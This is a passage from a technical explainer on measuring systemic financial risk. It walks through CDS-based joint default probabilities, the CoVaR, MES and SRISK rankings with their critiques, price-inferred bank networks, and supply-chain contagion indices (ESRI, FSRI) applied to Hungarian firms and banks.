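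- **Contagion:** B has lent to A. A gets into distress with probability 2 percent, and its losses then bring B down in a quarter of cases, which gives the joint 0.5 percent. B also gets into distress without A, with probability 1.5 percent.

The conditional probability is 25 percent in both cases and in both directions, even though in the second case B never harms A. A government deciding whether to rescue A would need to know which case it faces, because a rescue lowers B's probability of distress from 2 to 1.5 percent under contagion but leaves it at 2 percent under common exposure.

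Prices alone can't show whether banks are likely to fail together because they share exposures or because one bank's failure would damage the others. Segoviano and Goodhart note that Lehman, AIG, Washington Mutual and Wachovia were all particularly exposed to housing, which fits the first explanation. Estimating the damage from Lehman's failure itself would take data on its debts and a clearing calculation. CoVaR, the loss that the system would exceed only rarely if one bank is in distress, can't separate the two explanations either.

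The order of events can add some information. *A Multiplex Network Hawkes Model for Systemic Risk Measurement* (2026) studies 1,905 extreme jumps in the CDS spreads of 99 companies between 2004 and 2022, without converting the spreads into probabilities. It models how a jump at one company makes jumps at others more likely, through several possible channels. But a shared shock that reaches some companies before others can produce the same sequence.

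### Getting joint risk from the seller's own risk

Giglio found a way to get some information about joint default from prices. Large banks sell CDS contracts on one another. If the seller fails together with the insured bank, the buyer may receive only part of the payout. The buyer therefore pays less, and the spread becomes:

s = [P(A) − (1 − S) × P(A and B)] × (1 − R)

Here A is the insured bank, B is the seller, and S is the share of the payout that the buyer still receives if both fail. With P(A) at 2 percent, a joint probability of 0.5 percent, and R and S both at 30 percent, the spread is 1.155 percent. A bond issued by A doesn't depend on B, so it should yield 1.4 percent more than a safe bond. Dividing the difference between these two figures, 0.245 percentage points, by 0.7 × 0.7 recovers the joint probability of 0.5 percent. An analyst who ignored the seller's risk would estimate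 A's probability of failure at only 1.65 percent.

In practice, bonds also yield more because they are hard to sell, which widens the gap. Giglio therefore calculates the highest and lowest joint probabilities that the prices allow, without assuming a starting density. He applied the method to 15 large dealers from 2004 to 2010, using average quotes because he could not see each seller's price. The highest possible probability that at least four would default within a month was a few hundredths of a percent until March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. This upper limit peaked at about 1 percent in 2009, while the lowest possible probability was zero throughout.

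Giglio's result contradicts measures based on CDS spreads alone, including Segoviano and Goodhart's, which rose sharply before Bear Stearns collapsed. Giglio concludes that investors at that time feared the failure of one bank more than that of several. His range can rule out a high joint probability of failure, but it can't establish one because its lower end is zero.

Chen, Furman and Lin (2025), in *Marginal expected shortfall*, derive similar best and worst cases for a measure based on losses in a market fall. They assume that the analyst knows each company's risk but not how the risks are related. Partial information about shared exposures narrows the range between these cases.

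### Banks and governments in the euro area crisis

Radev applied Segoviano and Goodhart's method to 15 large euro area banks and ten governments from 2007 to 2011. For the banks, the probability that at least two would default peaked at 15 percent when he used correlations measured from CDS spreads, and at 25 percent when he assumed no correlation. Correlation can lower this probability because correlated banks also survive together. If 15 banks each have a 10 percent probability of default, the probability that at least two default is 45 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if they always default together. At individual probabilities of 1 percent, the two figures are almost equal, at 0.96 and 1 percent.

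Lucas and colleagues studied the same ten governments from 2008 to early 2013. Their model allows for day-to-day changes in correlations and sudden large moves in spreads. They compared the probabilities just before and after two sets of policy announcements. In May 2010, euro area leaders announced a rescue fund and the ECB announced purchases of government bonds. Between July and September 2012, the ECB promised to preserve the euro and set out a new purchase programme.

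| Probability over one year | 6 May 2010 | 11 May 2010 | 24 July 2012 | 7 September 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Greece both default | 3.8% | 1.7% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Greece defaults if Portugal does | 63% | 59% | 95% | 88% |
| Spain and Italy both default | 1.8% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Italy defaults if Spain does | 50% | 48% | 59% | 65% |

The joint probabilities fell by about 40 to 55 percent, while the conditional ones changed much less. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the announcements made each default look less likely but did not weaken the perceived ties between countries. The May 2010 estimate is weak evidence about those ties because the model's correlations change slowly and the two dates are only three trading days apart. The 2012 estimate is better evidence because it covers six weeks.

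Lucas and colleagues also repeated the calculations with four statistical models. The probability of two or more defaults was similar in all of them, but the conditional probabilities varied more.

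## Ranking banks with CoVaR, MES and SRISK

CoVaR, MES and SRISK rank banks using share prices, and SRISK also uses the banks' debts. Every listed bank has a share price, but only the largest institutions have actively traded default insurance. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) covers all three measures for American financial institutions, with share prices for 5,417 of them going back as far as 1925.

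### CoVaR: from the bank to the system

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that an institution exceeds only rarely. A bank with a weekly 95 percent VaR of 6.6 percent loses more than 6.6 percent of its share value in one week out of 20. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system given the state of one bank. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, compare a bad week for the bank with a typical one:

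Delta CoVaR = (CoVaR if the bank's loss equals its VaR) − (CoVaR if the bank's loss equals its median)

They estimate it with quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through the average of the data, while a 95 percent quantile regression fits a line that 95 percent of the observations lie below. Acharya and colleagues use ten years of weekly returns:

1. Find the bank's median loss and its 95 percent VaR.
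2. Plot the system's loss against the bank's loss for every week, and fit the 95 percent line. Its slope is b.
3. Read the line at the bank's VaR and at its median, and subtract. The result is b × (VaR − median loss).

Suppose the bank with a VaR of 6.6 percent has a median loss of zero, and the slope is 0.45. In a typical week for the bank, the system has a one in 20 chance of losing more than, say, 1.4 percent. In a bad week for the bank, that threshold rises to 4.4 percent, so Delta CoVaR is 3 percentage points. Multiplying Delta CoVaR by the market value of the bank's shares gives a dollar version that accounts for the bank's size.

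CoVaR defines each bank's bad week by how rare the loss is for that bank, using the same probability for every bank. If Adrian and Brunnermeier had used a fixed loss of 10 percent instead, a cautious bank could have looked more dangerous simply because a loss of that size would be more extreme for it.

### MES: from the system to the bank

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) starts from a fall in the market and asks how much the bank's shares lose on average:

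MES = −E(bank's return, given that the market's return is below c)

The simplest estimate of MES averages a bank's returns on the market's worst 5 percent of days. If each bank's MES is weighted by its share of the market's value, the weighted values add up to the market's average loss on those days. MES is therefore a bank's contribution to the market's loss in an accounting sense, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss the bank caused.

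The next table compares two invented banks, assuming normally distributed returns and weekly market volatility (standard deviation) of 2 percent. The steady bank is the one from the CoVaR example.

| | Steady bank | Volatile bank |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly volatility | 4% | 8% |
| Correlation with the market | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| VaR | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Market's expected loss for each 1% the bank loses | 0.45% | 0.15% |
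| Delta CoVaR | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Bank's expected loss for each 1% the market loses (beta) | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| MES | 7.4% | 9.9% |

The steady bank ranks first on Delta CoVaR and the volatile bank ranks first on MES. A bad week for the steady bank is usually a bad week for everyone, whereas the volatile bank often has bad weeks when others don't. But when the market falls, the volatile bank's shares fall further.

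### SRISK: adding debt

A large fall in a bank's share price matters more if the bank has a lot of debt. Brownlees and Engle (2017) introduced SRISK, which estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a severe market decline, usually a fall of at least 40 percent in six months. The S&P 500 index of American shares fell 41 percent in the 2007–2008 crisis, but over 18 months.

SRISK = k × (D + W × (1 − L)) − W × (1 − L)

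Here D is the bank's debt, W the market value of its equity, and L the expected fall in its share price in the scenario. The required ratio of equity to assets, k, is usually 8 percent. Since six-month falls of 40 percent are rare, analysts often extrapolate L from the daily MES using L ≈ 1 − exp(−18 × MES). A daily MES of 2.84 percent gives an L of 40 percent.

Suppose a bank has equity worth 100, debts of 900 and an L of 40 percent. After the fall, its equity is worth 60 and its assets 960. It needs equity of 0.08 × 960 = 76.8, so it is 16.8 short. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of debt.

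| Debts | Leverage before the fall | Equity needed after the fall | Equity left | SRISK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 5.5 | 40.8 | 60 | −19.2 (a surplus) |
| 690 | 7.9 | 60.0 | 60 | 0 |
| 900 | 10 | 76.8 | 60 | 16.8 |
| 1,900 | 20 | 156.8 | 60 | 96.8 |

All four banks have the same expected share-price fall, so MES would rank them equally. A bank with debts of 450 could still meet the requirement after a 60 percent fall in its share price, while one with debts of 900 would miss it after a fall of 22 percent.

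SRISK can also rise without any new borrowing, because leverage here depends on the market value of equity. If the share price of the bank with debts of 900 halves before the scenario begins, its SRISK rises from 16.8 to 44.4. Leverage also explains why Acharya and colleagues found that MES and Delta CoVaR were higher on average for non-banks, such as insurers and brokers, but SRISK relative to market value was higher for banks.

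Some researchers report surpluses as negative numbers, while others set them to zero. Federal Reserve staff argue in FEDS Notes (2020) that setting them to zero only after averaging still leaves SRISK too low. Suppose the bank with debts of 690 is equally likely to lose 20 or 60 percent of its share value. It has a surplus of 18.4 if it loses 20 percent and a shortfall of 18.4 if it loses 60 percent, so SRISK is zero. If the surplus were set to zero before averaging, the average shortfall would be 9.2. The staff propose a corrected version, SRISKv2, that defines the shortfall differently.

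### Which question each measure addresses

| Measure | Taken as given | Estimated | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta CoVaR | A bad week for the bank | Rise in the system's VaR | Bank to system |
| Exposure Delta CoVaR | A bad week for the system | Rise in the bank's VaR | System to bank |
| MES | A fall in the market | Average fall in the bank's share price | System to bank |
| SRISK | A 40 percent fall in the market | Capital the bank would lack | System to bank |

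Delta CoVaR comes closest to measuring the damage a bank does to others, while the other three measure vulnerability. Many researchers nevertheless describe MES and SRISK as a bank's contribution to systemic risk. For SRISK, they argue that a bank short of capital during a general crisis makes the crisis worse. That is plausible, but the SRISK calculation takes the crisis as given and does not estimate the bank's effect on others.

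Delta CoVaR doesn't establish that effect either. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe it only as a statistical measure of how losses move together. In the table of two banks, the steady bank's Delta CoVaR would be 3 percent even if the bank had no effect on any other bank and just held the same assets as the rest of the market.

### Rankings that follow beta and debts

Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, calculated Delta CoVaR, MES and SRISK for 94 large American financial firms from 2000 to 2010 and compared the ten highest-ranked firms on each measure every day. On 1,263 of 2,767 days, no firm was in all three top tens. On average, the top tens for MES and Delta CoVaR had about four firms in common, those for MES and SRISK two, and those for SRISK and Delta CoVaR one. On the last day of 2010, the Delta CoVaR top ten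 included H&R Block, which prepares tax returns, and the SRISK top ten included Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan.

Some disagreement is expected because CoVaR, MES and SRISK measure different things. The more serious criticism is that simpler measures could produce each ranking. If the link between a bank's returns and the market's is linear, MES equals the bank's beta multiplied by the market's average loss in bad periods. That loss is the same for every bank, so ranking by MES is the same as ranking by beta. In the data, the top-ten lists for MES and beta overlapped by 85 percent on average. Benoit and colleagues object that regulators already account for market risk, and that betas rise in downturns, so a capital charge based on MES would rise at the worst time.

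Until early 2007, the ten firms with the highest SRISK were almost exactly the ten most leveraged, but after the 2008 crisis they were almost exactly the ten with the largest liabilities. In the example above, debts of 900 add 72 to SRISK and the equity left after the crash subtracts 55.2, so debts unsurprisingly dominate the ranking of large banks.

A bank's Delta CoVaR equals its VaR multiplied by a fixed slope, so it adds information when a supervisor compares banks, whose slopes differ, but not when the supervisor follows one bank over time. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that measures based on current prices, including Delta CoVaR and MES, look low in calm periods, when risk is building up. They propose a forward-looking version that estimates future Delta CoVaR from market conditions and the bank's size, leverage and reliance on short-term funding.

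In *Robustness and informativeness of systemic risk measures*, Löffler and Raupach reply that the equivalence between MES and beta depends on linear returns. They add that Benoit and colleagues show the close match using averages over a decade, so it might not hold for current estimates. But Löffler and Raupach's work gives other reasons to distrust the rankings.

### Lower scores for riskier banks

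Löffler and Raupach show that a bank can reduce its Delta CoVaR by taking more risk. In their model, each bank's return combines a factor common to all banks with a component of its own. Suppose there are ten equal banks, and both the factor and the component have an annual volatility of 20 percent. If one bank doubles the volatility of its own component, its Delta CoVaR falls.

| | Before | After |
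|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility of the system | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| The bank's daily Delta CoVaR at the 99 percent level | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| The bank's daily MES in the worst 5 percent of days | 2.7% | 3.4% |

The system has become riskier, but the bank's Delta CoVaR has fallen because its losses are now less correlated with those of the other banks. The other nine banks still score 2.2 percent and so look more dangerous than the one that took the risk. A regulator who set capital requirements by Delta CoVaR would reward the bank for taking more risk. In a system of only two or three banks, the effect reverses because one bank's losses make up much of the system's losses. MES moves in the right direction in both cases.

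Contagion can also distort the rankings. Löffler and Raupach simulated 50 banks, one of which passes on part of its worst losses to the others. In some versions, the banks that received the losses had a higher Delta CoVaR than the bank that spread them. This happens because the infectious bank's own shock largely determines the system's loss when that bank is in trouble, so the loss varies little. The system's loss varies more when an infected bank is in trouble, which makes its extreme values worse. MES was usually higher for the infectious bank, but only slightly. In one case the figures were 3.10 and 2.94 percent, a gap that could equally come from a 7 percent difference in beta between two harmless banks.

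Banks can also hide risk from measures based on ordinary bad days. Löffler and Raupach describe a portfolio that buys insurance against moderate market falls and sells insurance against severe ones. It does better than the market when the market falls 2 percent in a day, but worse once the fall exceeds 2.5 percent. An MES estimated from the worst 5 percent of days gives most weight to moderate falls, so it can understate the portfolio's risk. Conversely, a portfolio fully protected against a crash can look risky because the cost of the protection lowers its returns on ordinary bad days.

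In *Pitfalls in the Use of Systemic Risk Measures* (2018), Löffler and Raupach find more such cases, including some with heavy-tailed losses. A change in a bank's size or contagiousness can increase the system's risk while lowering the bank's own score, or raise its competitors' scores more than its own. Adrian and Brunnermeier's position is that Delta CoVaR measures co-movement and not cause, which is a fair answer to the contagion example but doesn't help a regulator who wants to base capital requirements on the measure.

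### Unstable estimates

An analyst who accepts the definitions must still choose a statistical model, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, estimated MES for 92 American institutions with six standard methods. For each of the four banks they discuss in detail, the highest of the six estimates was usually about twice the lowest during the crisis. For Bank of New York Mellon, it was more than five times the lowest at one point in 2008.

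More extreme scenarios make the problem worse. For the same bank in January 2006, estimates of the expected loss on the market's worst 1 percent of days ranged from $0.35 to $18.02 on a $1,000 holding. The lowest figure came from a method that identified only one such day in the previous 500, and the bank's shares had hardly moved on that day.

Delta CoVaR estimates were also uncertain. When Danielsson and colleagues re-estimated the measure 1,000 times on reshuffled data, the ranges for State Street and JPMorgan overlapped so much that the researchers could not tell which bank was riskier. They also object that analysts use the worst 5 percent of days, which come about once a month. Extreme market turmoil comes perhaps once a decade, and prices may behave differently when it does.

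Pasieczna-Dixit (2025), in *How reliable are systemic risk measures?*, found similar instability in 47 European banks. She varied the assumed distribution of returns, the treatment of correlations, and the length and weighting of the historical data. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was more than 65 percent of the average, as when a bank's estimates range from 2 to 4 percent around an average of 3. She concludes that this variation makes rankings less dependable.

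Rankings are much steadier if the analyst keeps to one method. Benoit and colleagues found that each measure's ranking on one day had a correlation of at least 91 percent with its ranking the day before. Acharya and colleagues also use fixed settings, such as the 40 percent fall and the 8 percent requirement, which makes banks comparable but doesn't show that the settings are right. They defend the measures mainly by pointing to their record of identifying vulnerable banks and to the weakness of alternatives such as accounting ratios, which before 2007 gave the false impression that banks had plenty of equity. They recommend using market measures alongside regulators' stress tests, not in place of them.

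### Networks inferred from prices

CoVaR, MES and SRISK link each bank to the market as a whole. Other methods use prices to estimate links between individual banks. Billio and colleagues (2012) used Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, to link banks, insurers, hedge funds and brokers. The analyst estimates:

R_B(t) = a + b × R_B(t−1) + c × R_A(t−1) + error

Here R_A and R_B are the returns of institutions A and B. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, A's past returns help to predict B's, and the analyst draws a link from A to B. As with the jumps in CDS spreads, the order of events doesn't prove that A affects B. Some links will also be false: with 100 institutions there are 9,900 possible links, and a test with a 5 percent error rate would find about 495 by chance even if none existed.

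Diebold and Yilmaz (2014) measure spillovers through forecast errors. The analyst forecasts every bank's return some days ahead and calculates how much of each forecast's error comes from surprises at each of the other banks. For three banks, the shares might be:

| Forecast error of | From bank 1 | From bank 2 | From bank 3 | Total from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
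| Bank 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Bank 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Total to others | 50% | 60% | 20% | |

Bank 2 sends out the most and bank 3 receives the most. The average share from others, 43 percent, measures how connected the whole system is. But if past returns don't help predict future ones, the share between two banks starts as the square of their correlation, which is the same in both directions. Any difference between the directions then comes from the analyst rescaling each row to 100 percent.

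Duong, Moneta and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking*, tried to find the direction of effects within a single day, using daily returns for 51 listed European banks from January 2016 to June 2025. Their method assumes that same-day effects run in one order without loops, and that the banks' own shocks are independent and not normally distributed. Under those assumptions, the errors are independent of the explanatory variable when the affected bank's returns are regressed on the source bank's, but not in the reverse regression, so comparing the two reveals the direction.

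Duong and colleagues then add up direct and indirect effects. If a shock of 1 at bank A moves bank B by 0.5, and a shock of 1 at B moves bank C by 0.4, then the shock at A also moves C by 0.2 through B. A's impact score is the sum of its effects on other banks, each multiplied by the market value of the affected bank. Its vulnerability score is the sum of the effects it receives, each multiplied by the market value of the bank the effect comes from.

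Bankinter, FinecoBank and CaixaBank had the highest impact scores, while Crédit Agricole, Société Générale and BNP Paribas had the highest vulnerability scores. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). MES had a correlation of 0.45 with the vulnerability score but only 0.15 with the impact score, which fits the fact that it measures how distress in the system affects a bank.

The impact ranking is unstable. Duong and colleagues re-estimated the network 500 times on resampled data. Bankinter, ranked first, was in the top five in only 56 percent of runs, and its rank ranged from 1 to 31 even after excluding the most extreme 10 percent. Only 32 of the 214 links kept the same direction in at least 80 percent of runs. The vulnerability ranking was steadier. Tests also rejected the assumption of independent shocks for 14 of 1,326 pairs, so Duong and colleagues do not treat the links as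 proven causes.

### Why a price link is not a debt

A link inferred from prices shows that investors revalued two banks together, or one after the other, but not that either bank owes the other anything. Like a conditional probability, it may instead arise because both banks hold the same assets, as Pasieczna-Dixit points out. A large debt between two banks may have little effect on prices if investors don't know about it or expect a government to cover it.

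Links estimated from prices also don't include the amounts banks owe each other, so an analyst can't use them in a clearing calculation to work out whether bank B would survive bank A's default.

Price data are public and updated daily, unlike loan registers, and can reflect channels of contagion that nobody has thought to model. But they cover only banks with listed shares. Duong and colleagues left out banks that had failed or merged during the period, so their network can't show how those banks would have affected the others.

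## Calculating how a firm's failure spreads through supply chains and into banks

A factory can cost a bank money even if the bank has never lent to it. If the factory stops delivering a part that its customers need, they may have to stop production, run short of money and default on their loans. Share prices are of little use for tracking these effects because most firms are not listed. Researchers with access to tax records and credit registers can instead simulate how the losses spread.

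### How supply links differ from debts

A lender can't lose more than it has lent, and in the basic clearing model a loss doesn't grow as it passes through the network. But a missing delivery can cost the customer hundreds of times the delivery's value, because a carmaker that lacks a 50-euro part can't finish a 30,000-euro car.

Equity also does less to stop damage from spreading through supply chains than between banks. A bank with enough equity can absorb its losses without passing them to its lenders. If a bakery's miller fails, the bakery's equity protects its lenders, but its customers still go without bread unless it has flour in stock or can buy from another miller.

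A firm's failure also harms its suppliers, but only in proportion to what it bought from them. A supplier that sold 30 percent of its output to the failed firm loses 30 percent of its sales, whereas a customer that bought 30 percent of its inputs from it may have to stop production entirely.

### Production functions

A production function is a formula for how much a firm can produce from its inputs. In the Leontief type, the scarcest input limits output, while in the linear type, a missing input only reduces it. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, by Diem, Borsos and three co-authors, introduced the ESRI. It treats shops and services as roughly linear, since a hairdresser without shampoo can still cut hair. The Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use, lies between the two types. For example, a farmer with less land can partly make up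 for it with more fertiliser, but can't grow crops without any land.

The table shows a firm's output when one of its two inputs is in short supply and it can't buy more of the other, assuming it normally spends equally on both.

| Production function | Half of one input is missing | All of one input is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 50% | 0% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 71% | 0% |
| Linear | 75% | 50% |

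Firms usually need months to change how they make things, so the ESRI researchers rule out replacing one input with more of another. They combine the Leontief and linear types in a generalised Leontief function, which separates essential inputs from non-essential ones:

hᵢ = min(Eᵢ, Nᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the share of its normal output that firm i can still produce. Eᵢ is the share of its scarcest essential input that is still available. Nᵢ is 1 minus the share of the firm's input spending that normally goes on the non-essential inputs now missing. For a tyre maker, rubber is essential and consulting is not, at least in the short term. If the tyre maker has lost 20 percent of its rubber and all of its consultants, who account for 5 percent of its input spending, Eᵢ is 0.8 and Nᵢ is 0.95, so it can produce 80 percent of its normal output.

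Nobody has surveyed which inputs each Hungarian firm can do without, so the researchers assigned production functions by industry. In their main version, firms that make physical things, such as farms, factories and power companies, need inputs from one another but can do without services. For shops and service firms, every input is non-essential. This rule is rough, since it implies that an office without electricity loses only the small share of its output that corresponds to its electricity bill.

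### The ESRI calculation

The calculation starts from the recorded network, with every firm at 100 percent of its normal output:

1. Set the output of the firm under study to zero.
2. Pass the shock to customers. For each customer, work out how much of each input it has lost, and use its production function to find what it can still produce.
3. Pass the shock to suppliers. Each supplier's output falls in proportion to the sales it has lost.
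4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new output levels until no firm's output changes by more than 1 percent of its normal level.
5. Each firm now has one output level limited by its inputs and another limited by its sales. Take the lower of the two.

The index is then the share of all output that has disappeared:

ESRI = Σᵢ (sᵢ / S) × (1 − hᵢ)

Here sᵢ is firm i's normal sales to other firms, and S is the sum of these sales over all firms. The network excludes sales to households and foreign customers, so an ESRI of 23 percent refers to recorded trade between domestic firms and doesn't mean a 23 percent fall in gross domestic product (GDP).

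Step 2 also needs an estimate of how easily customers could replace the supplier. The researchers use the supplier's market share as a stand-in, reasoning that competitors can easily cover for a firm with 2 percent of the market but not for one with 60 percent. In their example, a supplier with a 10 percent market share provides half of one of a customer's inputs, and its production falls to 80 percent of its normal level. Without replacement, the customer would lose 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent of its output. Multiplying by the supplier's market share reduces the estimated loss to 1 percent.

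The calculation measures a supplier's market share relative to what its industry can still produce. A supplier therefore becomes harder to replace if the same crisis has hit its competitors, and a failed firm that had more than half the market counts as irreplaceable. Market share is a weak guide to how replaceable a supplier is where products differ, because two makers of electronic components may have no product in common.

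### A worked example

Suppose that firms A, B, C and D produce 10, 30, 40 and 20. A is B's only supplier of an essential input. B is C's only supplier of a non-essential input that accounts for a tenth of C's purchases. The table shows the output lost if A fails, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
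| As described | 10 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| A has only a fifth of its market | 10 | 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 18.5 |
| A's input is non-essential and a tenth of B's purchases | 10 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 13.4 |
| D sells a quarter of its output to A | 10 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 49 |

In the first row, A produces 10 percent of the output, but its failure removes 44 percent. In the second row, competitors that can still produce have the other 80 percent of the market, so the replaceability factor is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent, and B loses 25 percent of its output.

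The last row would look different if D sold to B instead of A. The algorithm would count no loss at D, even though B has stopped producing and no longer needs D's goods. The algorithm traces shortages and lost sales separately, so in the calculation a firm that stops for lack of an input doesn't reduce its orders from other suppliers. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which makes the ESRI too low.

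### Results for Hungary

The researchers calculated the index for each of the 91,595 firms in their 2017 data. The ESRI was about 23 percent for 32 firms (0.035 percent of the total). Only 165 firms had an ESRI above 1 percent, and the median was 0.00017 percent.

The 32 firms range from small to large, with sales that differ by a factor of up to about 10,000. They are in industries such as energy, chemicals, electronics, vehicles and machinery repair. About two-thirds of them form a core in which each firm depends critically on others, so if one stops, they all do. The remaining third are mostly small firms that supply the core with something essential. The output losses calculated for the 32 firms can't be added together, because each failure brings down the same core and removes largely the same output.

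Size predicts ESRI well for most other firms. On a logarithmic scale, a firm's sales and purchases explain about 90 percent of the variation in ESRI across the whole network. But firms of the same size can still differ enormously in ESRI, so a supervisor who watched only the largest firms would miss some of the most critical ones.

The researchers present their results as evidence against Hulten's theorem, which holds that in an efficient economy a shock to one firm affects total output in proportion to the firm's revenue. But the simulation can't test the theorem, because the large simulated cascades follow from the assumption that some inputs are essential. The next table shows how much the results depend on that assumption and on the replaceability factor.

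| Which inputs are essential | Riskiest group | Output lost if one of them fails | Riskiest group without the replaceability factor | Output lost without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs for all firms | 66 firms | 42% | 8,079 firms | 53% |
| All inputs, but only for firms that make physical things | 47 firms | 23% | 1,565 firms | 31% |
| Physical inputs, for firms that make physical things (main version) | 32 firms | 23% | 743 firms | 30% |
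| None | No such group | – | – | – |

A high-risk group exists only under the assumption that firms need certain inputs, and its size depends heavily on how easily firms can be replaced. In the main version, leaving out the market-share factor raises the number of critical firms from 32 to 743.

The list also changes quickly. Of the 32 firms in the riskiest group in 2016, only 20 were still there in 2017. A firm can leave the group if its customers find a second supplier or if it loses market share, and the data don't show which happened. Among all firms in both years, the correlation between the 2016 and 2017 values was 0.78.

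The ESRI measures the damage a firm's failure would cause, but doesn't estimate how likely the firm is to fail. The researchers recommend using it to rank firms and caution that it doesn't precisely forecast lost output.

### From lost production to bank losses

Tabachová, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability*, extended the ESRI calculation to lenders. They begin with the same cascade, using an industry survey to decide which inputs are essential, and then estimate each firm's lost profit:

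lost profit = (1 − h) × (sales − material costs)

A firm that produces less also buys less material, but the formula assumes that it keeps paying wages and rent. The firm defaults if the lost profit uses up its equity or its liquidity, which the researchers measure as short-term assets minus short-term debts. Banks then write off all their loans to it. The financial systemic risk index (FSRI) is the share of the banks' total equity that one firm's failure destroys through these write-offs.

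Suppose the four firms in the example have the following accounts, and their banks have combined equity of 50.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output still produced after A fails | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Sales minus material costs | 6 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Lost profit | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Short-term assets minus short-term debts | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Bank loans | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
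| Defaults? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The banks lose 6, so A's FSRI is 12 percent. Counting only A's own loan would give an estimated loss of 1, or 2 percent. Both firms default because they run out of liquid funds, although both still have equity.

Tabachová and colleagues applied the method to 2019 data on about 243,000 Hungarian firms and 27 banks. The riskiest firm's failure would cost the banks about 16 percent of their combined equity. A group of 17 firms, mostly in energy, communications and transport, would each cause losses close to 15 percent. The failure of any one of 308 firms could destroy more than 0.1 percent of the banks' equity.

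Bank loans were a poor way to identify the firms with the highest FSRI. Of the top 80, only 39 had loans from the banks in the sample, and 16 of those 39 had large enough reserves to survive their own stoppage, so they cause losses only through other firms. The firms with the largest loans, each worth about 1.5 percent of bank equity, usually triggered only small cascades. Complexity Science Hub's *Model Reveals Supply Chain Risks Pose Major Threat to Financial Stability* quotes the researchers as concluding that anyone who ignores supply links would miss the firms that matter most.

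A shortage of liquidity alone, as in the example, accounts for about half of the losses that the riskiest firms cause. Emergency loans could prevent many of the resulting defaults. The researchers later estimated that liquidity support worth 0.5 percent of the banks' equity would prevent losses of about ten times that amount.

### Attaching probabilities to the bank losses

The FSRI, like the ESRI, takes a firm's failure as given. To estimate how large losses might be in a typical year, Tabachová and colleagues drew 10,000 scenarios in which each firm stopped production at random, with the default probability Hungary's central bank had estimated for it. About 1 percent of firms failed in each scenario. Including supply links multiplied the average bank's expected loss by 4.3 and the loss it would exceed in only 1 scenario in 20 by 4.5.

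In most scenarios, the banking system as a whole lost about 1 percent of its equity. In a second group, where one of the riskiest firms failed, losses clustered around 15 percent. Without supply links, losses never exceeded about 2.5 percent.

The multipliers may be inaccurate for several reasons. A firm that defaults on a loan often keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors, but in the simulation it stops producing at once. The researchers also point out that default probabilities estimated from past data already include some defaults caused by the failure of a supplier or customer, so adding a simulated cascade counts part of the risk twice. On the other hand, they drew the initial failures independently, although a recession makes many firms fail at the same time, which would make large losses more likely.

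### Adding loans between banks

Banks that lose money on loans to firms can pass the losses on to the banks that have lent to them. *A data-driven econo-financial stress-testing framework* (Fialkowski, Diem and colleagues, 2025) adds this stage to the model, using Bardoscia and colleagues' version of DebtRank to trace the losses. It uses Hungarian data for 2019 with 19 banks.

They simulated 1,000 COVID-19 crises instead of random failures, following the approach Diem and colleagues had used to compare firm and industry networks. They estimated the size of the shocks from the fall in firms' employment between January and May 2020. The table shows the resulting losses as a percentage of the banks' combined equity.

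| Losses included | Average | Exceeded in one scenario out of 20 | Average of the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults caused by the initial shock | 3.6% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Plus defaults caused by supply contagion | 6.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Plus losses passed between banks | 6.6% | 7.9% | 8.7% |

The study's best-known result is that supply contagion raises the losses from interbank contagion by 70 percent, which Complexity Science Hub headlined *Supply Chain Crises Increase Banks' Credit Risks by 70%*. This figure covers only the losses that banks pass to one another, which are the smallest part of the total. Those losses average 0.6 percent of equity with supply contagion, so they would be about 0.35 percent without it.

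The method should produce an increase of about this size. Supply contagion raises the banks' losses on loans to firms by about two-thirds, from 3.6 to 6.0 percent. DebtRank passes losses on in proportion as long as no bank fails, so interbank losses should also rise by about two-thirds. The 70 percent increase therefore mostly reflects the higher loan losses being passed on between banks.

Individual banks differ widely from the average. One bank had no direct exposure to the supply network, yet the loss it would exceed in one scenario out of 20 rose from 3.1 to 5.4 percent of its equity once the researchers included supply contagion. The whole increase came through its loans to other banks. By the same measure, supply contagion raised another bank's interbank loss from 7.6 to 14.9 percent of its equity. In some scenarios, a bank's interbank losses more than tripled.

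Fialkowski and colleagues also recalculated the damage from single failures. The failure of the riskiest firm would cost the banks 22 percent of their equity, or 24 percent with interbank contagion included. The failure of the second-largest bank would cost 16.6 percent. Interbank contagion added 12 percent to the losses from the riskiest firms and up to 28 percent for some others. Its effect was modest because these banks had lent about 12 times as much to firms as to one another. It could be larger in a country with a bigger interbank market.

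### Inventories, prices and replacement suppliers

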